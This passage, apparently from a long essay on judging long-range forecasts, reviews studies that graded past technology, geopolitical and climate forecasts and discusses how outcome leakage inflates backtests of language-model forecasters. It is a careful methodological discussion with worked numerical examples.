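Some researchers have graded old forecasts anyway. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Muehlhauser commissioned, checked forecasts from 16 reports, including *The Limits to Growth*. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast in 1967. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti 2018) collected predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel.

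| Study | Forecasts graded | Horizon | Who graded them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins | 423, on technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources | 10 years or more | Analysts at a consulting firm | More accurate than uninformed guesses |
| Albright | 100, on technology | Up to 33 years | A panel of technologists and futurists | Fewer than half "good and timely" |
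| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | 20–29 years | Ten scientists employed by the US Army | Accuracy "quite high" |

Each study defined success differently, which may be why these results seem to conflict. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years either way. Under that rule, the 28-year carbon dioxide forecast could be off by more than eight years. Carbon dioxide reached 380 parts per million in about 2005, so the forecast would count as a success even though it was wrong about 2000.

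Muehlhauser thought the rule led to odd verdicts because it treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. Suppose someone predicted in 1970 that a city would have 5 million people in 2000. The forecast would count as a success if the city passed 5 million in 1992 and had 8 million by 2000, but as a failure if the city stopped growing at 4.9 million.

The comparison with uninformed guesses is also doubtful. The accuracy of a randomly guessed date depends on the range of years it is drawn from, and a wide range makes it easy to beat. In an earlier study by the same group, Fye and colleagues (2013) concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses. Forecasts succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time for horizons up to ten years and 14 percent of the time for longer ones. Muehlhauser found neither study's benchmark convincing and advised against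 drawing major conclusions from the study he had commissioned.

Missing data could have biased Mullins's results as well. Her team extracted 769 forecasts and considered 761 of them specific enough to assess, but could verify only 435. Governments and international agencies keep good records of things like population and food production, which tend to change slowly. If the forecasts that the team couldn't verify were mostly about less predictable things, the results would overstate how accurate the forecasts were overall.

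### Were the good results skill?

Kahn and Wiener called their 100 innovations "very likely" by the end of the century. If "very likely" meant a 90 percent chance, about 90 should have happened, but Albright's panel found that fewer than 50 had. Forecasts about computers and communication did better, with about 80 percent correct. Albright attributes this to the falling costs and rising capabilities of these technologies, which were already clear trends in 1967 that forecasters could extend.

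That is plausible, but he had nine fields to choose from and knew which had done best. If every forecast had the same 45 percent chance of success, and the fields were equal in size, at least one field would score 80 percent or more about one time in eight. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had said in advance that forecasts about computing would succeed.

Kott and Perconti found high accuracy partly because they used a generous standard. They counted a prediction as entirely true if the technology existed in any country as a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental system in use, even if no country had adopted it widely. They didn't require wide adoption because armies often put off buying a weapon until they need it. A later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), puts the accuracy at 76 percent or better,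 depending on how one defines an accurate forecast.

The study lacks a benchmark. Almost any technology that engineers were already working on in 1995 might exist somewhere as a prototype 25 years later, so a forecaster who simply listed such projects might have scored just as well. The examples Kott and Perconti give are also all predictions that something *would* exist, and scoring only such predictions does not penalize forecasters for what they failed to foresee.

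None of these studies seems to have hidden the forecasts' origins from the graders. Albright's panel rated a single well-known list, so its members presumably knew whose it was. Mullins's analysts worked in a database that also recorded each forecast's method and type of publication. Kott and Perconti gave their assessors short, reworded statements, but they don't mention hiding the sources in their account of the grading. Knowing the source matters most when a forecast is vague, because a grader who admires the author can interpret it generously.

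### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by designing the test before the outcomes were known. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists in world politics for probabilities on precise questions, and by 2022 the 25-year forecasts had come due. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

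Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
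|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change anywhere | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual rate of change for every case | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The second row is a hard benchmark to beat, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew how often change would occur. Experts and non-experts both still beat it at 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the experts gave an average 25-year probability of 72 percent to the cases that happened and 9 percent to those that did not, while the non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew with the horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

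The researchers decided for themselves what had happened, but they applied each decision to every forecaster's answer, so they could not help anyone by reading one forecast generously. They also checked whether disputed decisions affected the scores. For example, counting the conflict between China and India as a border change worsened the 25-year scores of experts and non-experts about equally, from 0.15 to 0.17.

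The main weakness is the small number of events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests were a response to India's. The significance test for the experts' advantage treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate observations. But most countries appear six times, so there is much less independent evidence than 126 observations would suggest, as with the overlapping 25-year windows of economic growth.

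Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, which they describe as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 percent of the answers were zero.

The researchers also fit a curve to the growth in errors and extended it to 100 years, where the nuclear experts were still projected to beat a forecaster who always says 50 percent. But that is a low standard when events are rare. Always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, while predicting no change, which requires no knowledge, scored a better 0.12 at 25 years.

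The forecasters were also asked in 1997 how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years. The proliferation experts put the chance at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. The experts scored better because no nuclear weapon was used. If one had been used in those ten years, the experts would have had the worse average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

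### Why climate projections did better

The strongest evidence that long-range forecasts can work comes from climate science. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues examined 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007. According to NASA, they compared each with the temperatures observed up to the end of 2017. As published, ten were consistent with the warming that occurred.

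A climate model calculates how temperature responds to greenhouse gases and other influences, but someone has to supply a figure for how much coal people will burn. Scientists express the combined effect of these outside influences as a "forcing," the change in the balance between the energy that reaches the planet and the energy that leaves it, in watts per square meter. A projection can therefore be wrong because the forcing was wrong or because the model's response to it was wrong.

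To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing,

$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F},$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature and $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing. This works because temperature rises roughly in proportion to forcing. Some invented figures show what the correction does.

| | Forcing added per decade | Warming per decade (°C) | Warming per unit of forcing |
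|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Model A's physics was right, but it predicted 50 percent too much warming because emissions grew more slowly than assumed. Model B predicted the temperature perfectly, but only because two errors canceled. Correcting for the difference between assumed and actual emissions removes Model A's error and exposes Model B's, so the correction can count for or against a model. After Hausfather and colleagues applied it, the number of projections consistent with observations rose from 10 to 14.

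Which number matters depends on the question. Someone in 1990 who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be needed the published projection, including its assumption about emissions. The corrected comparison tests how temperature responds to emissions, which is what a government needed to know when deciding whether to cut them. Meese and Rogoff also gave their exchange-rate models the actual values of their inputs, and the models still could not beat a no-change forecast.

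The climate models were based on a theory that people could test separately from the temperature record. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation, and energy will still be conserved in 2100, as it was in 1970. The 1960 population equation, by contrast, got its constants from the same population figures it extrapolated. Climate scientists could also use their theory to predict when temperatures would depart from their past trend. In 1970 the world had not warmed for about three decades, so a curve fitted to recent temperatures would have missed the warming that followed, which the models predicted.

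All 17 projections concern one planet over overlapping periods, so they amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests. They were also tested on about one degree of warming or less, and larger changes could bring responses that the record doesn't yet contain. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argues that the results should increase confidence that the models are right "for mostly the right reasons," but adds that there is still real uncertainty about how sensitive the climate is.

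Hausfather and colleagues knew whose models they were evaluating, and one of them works at NASA, which had developed some of the models. But they scored the models by calculation and published the data and code so that others can repeat it.

### When the "if" doesn't happen

Climate projections have the form "if emissions follow this path, temperature will rise by this much." Many other long-range forecasts are also conditional, so a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can often say that the condition was not met, which is sometimes a fair defense and sometimes an excuse.

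Graders have handled conditional forecasts in different ways. Kott and Perconti deleted the conditions. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they changed this to say that it would be available. The forecast can then be graded, but the forecaster gets full credit or full blame for a claim she never made. Hausfather and colleagues instead replaced the assumed forcing with the actual one and worked out what the model implied. They could do this because scientists had independently estimated the forcing, and the model could be used to calculate what should happen at other values.

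Most forecasts come with no such rule. If an engineer says that a fusion plant will open by 2040 if funding doubles, but funding rises by only a tenth, nobody can calculate what she would have predicted for that increase. Her forecast is untested and should not count as a success or a failure.

One remedy is to also ask forecasters how likely the condition is. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 estimating whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons by 2007. One sees a 90 percent chance of weapons if the regime survives, but only a 20 percent chance that it survives. The other sees a 20 percent chance of weapons if it survives and a 90 percent chance that it survives. Each multiplies the two numbers and gets 18 percent.

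The regime survived and tested a weapon in 2006, so both forecasters get a poor Brier score of 0.67 on the combined question. Scoring the parts separately is more informative:

| | Would the regime survive? | If so, would it get the bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Second forecaster | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The first understood the weapons program and the second understood the regime, so a reader in 2007 would want to ask them different questions about the future.

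A related defense is that a forecast was almost right. Someone who predicted an Iranian bomb by 2022 might say that Iran came very close. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had succeeded, the experts' advantage grew slightly, so this one near miss would not overturn the result. But forecasters who can decide for themselves which of their misses were near misses can excuse almost any wrong forecast.

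### Forecasts that change what people do

Forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict, because companies and governments react to them. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was following a smooth upward curve. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) points out that the curve predicted progress so well that the semiconductor industry's association adopted it in its technology roadmap. From then on, companies had a shared schedule to meet, so the later success of "Moore's law" partly reflects the forecast's influence and can't all be credited to foresight.

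The military forecasts may have benefited in the same way. Kott and Perconti explain that armies use technology forecasts to decide which systems to develop, and one of their five sources describes a US Army project about future warfare. If the Army funded what its own officers predicted, some of the predictions helped bring about the technologies.

If people act on a warning and the harm doesn't occur, a grader who sees only the outcome can't tell whether the warning worked or was a false alarm. Suppose an engineer gives a 60 percent chance that a city will run short of water within 20 years, and a skeptic gives 10 percent. The city builds a reservoir because of the warning, and no shortage occurs. The engineer gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the skeptic gets a better score of 0.01, even if the city would have run short without the reservoir.

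It would have been better to ask each of them for two forecasts, one with a new reservoir and one without. Only one of each pair could be tested, but the skeptic would no longer get credit for a forecast that came true because of a reservoir he had thought unnecessary. Correcting climate projections for forcing does something similar. If governments cut emissions because of a projection, the correction uses the lower emissions, so the model isn't penalized for the effect of its own projection.

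### Which forecasts survive to be graded?

People remember unusual forecasts. In 2014 newspapers praised the writer Isaac Asimov for predictions he had made 50 years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of no systematic count of his hits and misses. When many people make bold predictions, a few will be right by luck, and later writers are likely to quote those. Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting is impossible quote a few famous failures, while people who think it is possible quote a few famous successes.

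Formal studies also filter the forecasts they grade. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's source documents partly for their analytical rigor. Kott and Perconti left out publications with too few technical details or no clear date. These choices were sensible, because nobody can grade a vague forecast. But people who write precise, dated forecasts may be more careful than other forecasters, or may choose easier subjects, so the results don't necessarily apply to other forecasts.

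The surest way to avoid this is to record every forecast in advance and grade them all. On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. Brooks (2019) began a yearly review of them and promised to leave the original text unedited. He grades his own predictions, but readers can check his verdicts against what he wrote.

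Early grades of such a list can mislead, though, because a forecast that something will happen by 2050 can come true in 2026 but can't fail until 2050. Suppose 100 unrelated events each have a 30 percent chance of happening by 2050, and 12 have happened so far. A forecaster who correctly said 30 percent for each event has a Brier score of 0.49 on those 12 (lower is better), while one who said 90 percent for each has 0.01. If 30 have happened by 2050, the scores on all 100 will be 0.21 and 0.57, and the ranking will reverse. The same bias can affect early grades of AI scenarios that haven't reached their end dates.

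Open Philanthropy followed Muehlhauser's advice and kept recording its own forecasts. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, graded those that had come due and found that the longer-range ones were no less accurate. Few if any of the graded forecasts can have been ten-year forecasts, because the organization was too young. Its longest-range forecasts had not yet come due.

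## Can the past stand in for the future?

Open Philanthropy is waiting for its own forecasting record to mature. A forecaster who can't wait has to test her method on outcomes that are already known. If her subject's history is too short, she can add the histories of similar subjects, as Lunsford and West did with economic series from many countries. She can also imagine herself at some past date and forecast what came next, but then she has to ignore what she knows about what happened after that date, which is very hard for people and, so far, for language models.

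### Many short histories instead of one long one

A record of 34 annual solar panel prices is long enough to test only one 20-year forecast, unless the forecast periods overlap. To address this shortage of data, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed that the costs of all technologies follow the same kind of random process, at different speeds. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years.

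If $y_t$ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$, their model is

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, or average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Without the shocks, this is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line to the logarithms, which treats each shock as temporary, so that cost returns to the line the next year. In a random walk the shocks are permanent and add up. Farmer and Lafond found that this version forecast more accurately on average, especially at short horizons.

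To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they estimated the drift from the latest $m$ yearly changes and extended it. The forecast can go wrong because of the $\tau$ new shocks, whose variances add up to $K^2\tau$. It can also go wrong because the estimated drift is off. The variance of that estimate is $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by $\tau$, which adds $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together,

$$\text{error variance}=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

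The table shows the part in brackets, which is the error variance as a multiple of one year's shock variance.

| Horizon | 5 past changes | 33 past changes | 100 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 years | 30 | 13 | 11 |
| 20 years | 100 | 32 | 24 |
| 50 years | 550 | 126 | 75 |

When a trend is estimated from only five past changes, uncertainty about the trend accounts for four-fifths of the error variance in a 20-year forecast. A longer record reduces that uncertainty but not the variance from future shocks.

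Farmer and Lafond also used the formula to pool forecast errors across technologies and time horizons. They divided each error by the technology's estimated $K$ and by the square root of the bracketed term, which puts a two-year error for memory chips on the same scale as a 20-year error for milk. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors should follow one known bell-shaped distribution, with slightly fat tails because $K$ is an estimate.

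### Did the errors match?

Farmer and Lafond ran a rolling-origin backtest with $m=5$ and horizons of up to 20 years, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the mean squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implied.

The likely reason is that neighboring shocks tend to go in the same direction, so they accumulate faster than independent ones. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, $\theta$, for how much of last year's shock carries over into this year's change. With $\theta=0.63$, the predicted distribution of errors fit the real errors well. Depending on the measure, 16 to 21 percent of datasets simulated from the model strayed further from the prediction than the real errors did.

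Part of this agreement is built in, because they chose 0.63 to match the size of those same errors. The values estimated from individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, and with that value the distribution no longer fit. But one number had to match 20 horizons at once, which left little room for overfitting. The test is good evidence about how errors grow and are distributed, and weaker evidence about how large they are.

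Also, few of the 6,391 forecasts test long horizons. Based on the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for even one 20-year forecast. Of the 121 forecasts that long, 54 are for American milk, which has a 79-year record. Farmer and Lafond found that their overall results hold when they weight every technology equally and when they drop half the technologies at random, but neither check adds any 20-year forecasts. There are also signs that costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

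### Solar panels in 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15. For 2030 the horizon is 17 years, and the central forecast is

$$0.82\times e^{-0.10\times17}\approx \$0.15.$$

The term in brackets is $17+17^2/33\approx25.8$, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is $0.15\sqrt{25.8}\approx0.76$. That gives a 95 percent range of about 3 to 67 cents. Setting $\theta$ to 0.63 nearly doubles the variance and widens the range to between 2 cents and $1.13. The chance that panels cost more in 2030 than in 2013 rises from about 1 percent to 5 percent, the figure Farmer and Lafond report.

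The top of the wider range is almost 60 times the bottom, even though the technology has three decades of data and a fairly steady trend. A much narrower range for a newer technology would therefore need some other justification. The solar forecast is now being tested, and its target date is 2030.

### Which technologies belong in the pool?

Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find. They classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, and the chemical data come largely from a book that a consulting firm published in 1972. Technologies that companies abandoned early rarely have long price series, so they are probably missing from the data.

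The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped are a bigger concern. They wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they removed those without a statistically significant fall in cost. But they applied this filter to each technology's whole record, including the years that the backtest treated as the future. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting it in its early years would not have known to leave it out, and Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Their error distribution therefore applies to technologies that are known to improve, and a forecaster usually doesn't know whether a new technology will.

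The fusion analyst from earlier is in a worse position, because the formula requires at least four yearly changes in cost and fusion power has no cost record. She could borrow a drift from the pool, but the drifts range from about 1 percent a year, for carbon black, to 57 percent, for DNA sequencing. Over 20 years, the first would make fusion power about 18 percent cheaper and the second would cut its cost by a factor of 20 million. She can't simply borrow a typical $K$ either, because the technologies that improved faster were also less predictable.

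So the pool can show how far to trust an existing trend, but not whether a new one will begin. Farmer and Lafond call it "a bold assumption" that all technologies follow a random process of the same form, and that assumption has the least support for an unprecedented technology. A follow-up by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extends the approach to experience curves, in which cost depends on how much of a technology people have produced. Experience curves may describe costs better, but a forecaster who uses them must also predict production.

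### Why a person can't forecast the past blind

Farmer and Lafond's formula uses only the numbers they enter, so they can easily leave out later data. It is much harder for a person to set aside what she knows about later events. Suppose an economist today tries to say what chance she would have given, in January 2007, to a severe banking crisis within two years. She knows that the crisis happened. She can lower her estimate to compensate, but to know how far to lower it, she would need to know what she would have said in 2007.

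Knowing about the crisis also affects the forecaster's work before she gets to a number. She will look up mortgage defaults rather than the many other things that worried people in 2007. Even if she limits herself to documents from the time, she will still tend to pick the ones that turned out to matter. Nobody can measure how much her memory of the crisis helped her, because nobody can remove it and ask her again.

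Roodman's backtests had this weakness too, because he knew about the industrial revolution when he chose his equation.

Researchers can study the same problem in language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. They can ask one model thousands of questions about events before and after its training data end, change only the date in a question, or compare two models whose data end at different times.

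### How the answer leaks into a backtest

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows several ways leakage can make a model look like a better forecaster than it is.

The choice of questions can give the answers away. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have an answer by 2025 only if she had died. A model can infer this from the test date without any forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, had this kind of flaw.

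Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can give away their answers, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what didn't. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this in advance, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on a set of four-choice questions made from news, and gave it no documents to read. It chose correctly up to 80 percent of the time on later questions from the set, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

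Search results can also leak information from after the forecast date. Many forecasting systems search for news before they answer, and in a backtest researchers restrict the search to pages from before that date. But websites update pages without changing the date. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated January 14 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured pages about the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of by then.

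Finally, the model may have learned the outcome during training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data end, but it is only approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly said that the two had met on November 15. They admit that this isn't conclusive, since newspapers in October had already discussed a possible November visit and the model could have guessed the date.

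### Why newer models leave less to test

The simplest precaution is to use only questions whose answers became known after the model's cutoff, or better, after its release. Paleka and colleagues show that the time between the cutoff and today has been getting shorter. Developers now train models on data from closer to the release date and replace them sooner.

A shorter window contains fewer questions, and all of them have short horizons. To backtest a ten-year forecast in 2026, a researcher would need a model with no training data from after 2016. If developers start to update models continuously, the window could disappear.

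The questions in a short window also tend to depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a model that works like an election. Suppose two candidates have equal chances, and many policies each have a two-thirds chance of passing if the first wins and a one-third chance if the second does. An honest forecaster gives every policy 50 percent and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A reckless one assumes that the first candidate will win and gives every policy 67 percent. Her expected score is 0.22 if that candidate wins and 0.33 if not, so she beats the honest forecaster half the time, however many policies there are. Testing over several separate periods would expose her, but a short window doesn't contain them.

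### Telling a model to forget

Many economists have instead told models not to use information from after a chosen date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models can do this. In one prompt, they gave the model US interest rates, growth and inflation for spring 2005, told it that the date was May 15, 2005, and asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. They told it to use no other information from after May 2002.

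The researchers ask the question many times to get a distribution of forecasts. They then repeat this with today's date changed to one long after the model's release, leaving the economic figures and the 2002 limit unchanged. A model that obeys the instruction has the same information in both cases, so the two distributions should match. If they don't, the model is probably using something it remembers about 2005 and 2006.

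A second version lets the model use everything up to the forecast date, to check whether background knowledge inflates its backtests. Its training data covers the background to 2005 in detail, but will contain much less about the background to the real forecasts it makes after release. Its backtests could therefore be too good even if it never uses a memorized outcome.

None of the models that Eliseev and Seleznev tested passed either version. In a response they give as an example, Kimi K2 predicted that the rate would rise from 3 percent to 5 percent, and its explanation relied on how the Federal Reserve had behaved in the 1990s. The rate did reach 5 percent in May 2006. The explanation is reasonable, and a reader can't tell whether the answer came from reasoning or from memory.

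These tests can detect leakage but don't measure how much it improves a model's score. A mismatch also isn't complete proof of leakage, because a sensible forecaster whose knowledge stopped in 2002 might be more cautious about a date decades later than about 2005, even if she were given the same figures for both.

### Checking each reason for a forecast

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leakage in the reasons a model gives. They split its explanation into separate claims and find when each claim became public. They estimate each claim's influence by removing different combinations of claims and seeing how the forecast changes. The leakage rate is the share of total influence that comes from claims not yet public. If a forecast depends on three claims with influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and one of the weaker two was not yet public, the rate is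 20 percent.

They also built a system that tries to prevent leakage. It searches for evidence with a date filter, drafts a forecast, discards any claims that are too recent, and searches for replacements. It then makes a final forecast from only the question and the claims that passed. The table gives results for 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs. Each cell has the leakage rate, then the Brier score.

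| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| Search with claim checking | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

Checking the claims removed 83 to 89 percent of the leakage that remained with date-filtered search and made the Brier scores only slightly worse. The models could not have remembered the answers to another 827 questions, which were settled after the cutoffs. The leakage rate on these questions with date-filtered search was still 17 to 19 percent, so the recent information must have come from the search results. This is strong evidence that date filters alone don't prevent leakage.

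The method is less convincing as a check on memory, because it examines only what a model writes. If a model has memorized an outcome but supports its forecast with older facts, every claim will pass, as Kimi K2's explanation of the interest rate probably would. The model that makes the final forecast also has its memory intact. The small loss in accuracy might therefore mean either that leakage had helped little or that some of it remained.

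### Correcting the score

Another approach is to accept that a backtest leaks and estimate by how much. The usual method is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and to treat better scores before the cutoff as a sign of memory. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this method can find leakage where there is none. They took five leading models, used only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff so that none could have seen the answers, and compared scores on the earlier and later halves of those questions. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier score, and would have failed the usual check.

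Their explanation is that a model legitimately has more information about the period near its cutoff, and that information then goes out of date. This produces the same pattern as leakage, and they prove that backtest scores alone can't distinguish the two, however many questions there are. If a model's Brier score on old questions is 0.10, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1.

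A small leak can also have a large effect. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give a 40 percent chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint trace of the outcome in its training data raises the forecast to 70 percent, halfway to certainty, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

To measure leakage, a researcher needs some outside reference. Zhang and Stadie suggest using a second model whose training ended before any of the questions were settled. Here is how it works with invented Brier scores:

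| | Before the first model's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Model with an earlier cutoff | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The second model can't have seen any of the answers, so its change of 0.02 must have causes other than leakage. If the first model's score without leakage would have changed by the same amount, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.04 of its change, and its corrected score before the cutoff is 0.16. But a less capable model may benefit less from recent knowledge, in which case this estimate of leakage would be too high.

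The other reference is the cutoff itself. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in errors right at the cutoff suggests that it memorized earlier answers. Zhang and Stadie tested both methods on pairs of models with leaks they had planted. The methods detected the leaks, tracked their size and found none in the clean models. Among leading models, the researchers found a clear sign of leakage at a cutoff in one. Five others had looked suspicious on the usual check but showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested.

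This seems to conflict with the fake-date tests, which every model failed, because the two studied different periods. Eliseev and Seleznev asked about well-known economic figures from years before the cutoff, which many training documents repeat. Few documents about the latest outcomes exist yet at the cutoff, so a model has had less chance to memorize them. A clean result at the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a backtest set in 2005 would also be clean.

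### Do backtests agree with live results?

The most direct check is to give the same system both a backtest and a live test. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with systems that search for information and then forecast stock returns, market reactions to news and company accounts. It compares three periods: before the model's cutoff, after the cutoff but with known outcomes, and live.

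Scores were higher before the cutoff than after it in 25 of 27 comparisons across three models, three tasks and the Chinese, US and Hong Kong markets. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized outcomes. That is plausible, but Zhang and Stadie showed that this kind of before-and-after comparison is unreliable. The sizes of the gaps also raise doubts. Two of the models scored about 0.1 higher before the cutoff on US companies' accounts, but more than 0.4 higher on Chinese companies' accounts. Memory alone would explain this only if the two models had memorized Chinese accounts far better than American ones.

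The comparison with live results is more informative. For the US market, Liu and colleagues compared one-week backtests after the cutoff with one-week live tests, varying only how strictly they controlled the search. The table shows the average gap between backtest and live scores over nine combinations of model and task, on a scale where 1 is best.

| Control on search results | Average gap |
|---|---|
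| None | 0.120 |
| Only pages and versions dated before the forecast | 0.062 |
| The same, plus a language model that rejects doubtful pages | 0.029 |

The gap narrowed in all nine cases under the strictest control, so leaked search results probably caused much of the original gap. A carefully controlled backtest can therefore come close to live performance a week ahead, but the results don't show whether it can do the same for forecasts years ahead. They also don't cover the strongest models of 2026, because Liu and colleagues chose older models that would all share a period with known outcomes after their cutoffs.

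### Models that have read only old text

A cleaner solution would be to train a model only on text written up to, say, 1950 and ask it about 1975, since it would have no memory of the outcomes to suppress. Eliseev and Seleznev describe a 2025 project by He and colleagues, who built a series of language models, each limited to what people knew by a particular year. But training a new model for every year is expensive, and every such project Eliseev and Seleznev know of uses models several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones.

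Such small models are not a fair test of how well a modern model forecasts decades ahead, because a small model might forecast 1975 badly on account of its size. Zhang and Stadie raise a related objection to using these models as a reference for newer ones. They argue that a model old enough for its training data to contain none of the answers is too out of date to stand in for the model being tested.

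A larger model trained on old text would remove that excuse, but hindsight could still affect the test. The people running it would choose the questions knowing what had happened by 1975, and librarians and archivists may have been more likely to preserve texts from before 1950 that later proved important.

Even if researchers avoided these problems, they would still have only one history to test against. They could ask the 1950 model ten thousand questions about 1975, but most of the answers would depend on the same few developments, such as the Cold War, cheap oil until 1973 and the absence of a nuclear war. A model that happened to predict those would do well on thousands of questions. To find out whether it was skilled or lucky, researchers would have to repeat the test with models whose data ends in other years, and only four 25-year tests fit in a century without overlapping.

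## Can a forecast be scored before its outcome is known?

To score a 2050 forecast this year without relying on the past, a forecaster needs something other than the outcome to compare it with. Researchers have tried using her answers to questions that will be resolved soon, her reactions to early events, other people's forecasts, and her own forecasts of related things. All of these tests can miss an error that every forecaster shares.

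### Questions that come due soon

The simplest substitute is to ask the same people short-range and long-range questions, grade their short-range answers, and give more weight to the long-range views of those who did best. This works only if the same knowledge and habits make people accurate at both horizons.

Suppose two forecasters judge 100 possible changes in the world. One expects little to change at any horizon and gives each change a 2 percent chance within two years and 10 percent within fifty. The other says 15 and 50 percent. If 5 of the changes happen within two years and 40 within fifty, their Brier scores (lower is better) are:

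| Forecaster | After 2 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expects little change | 0.048 | 0.33 |
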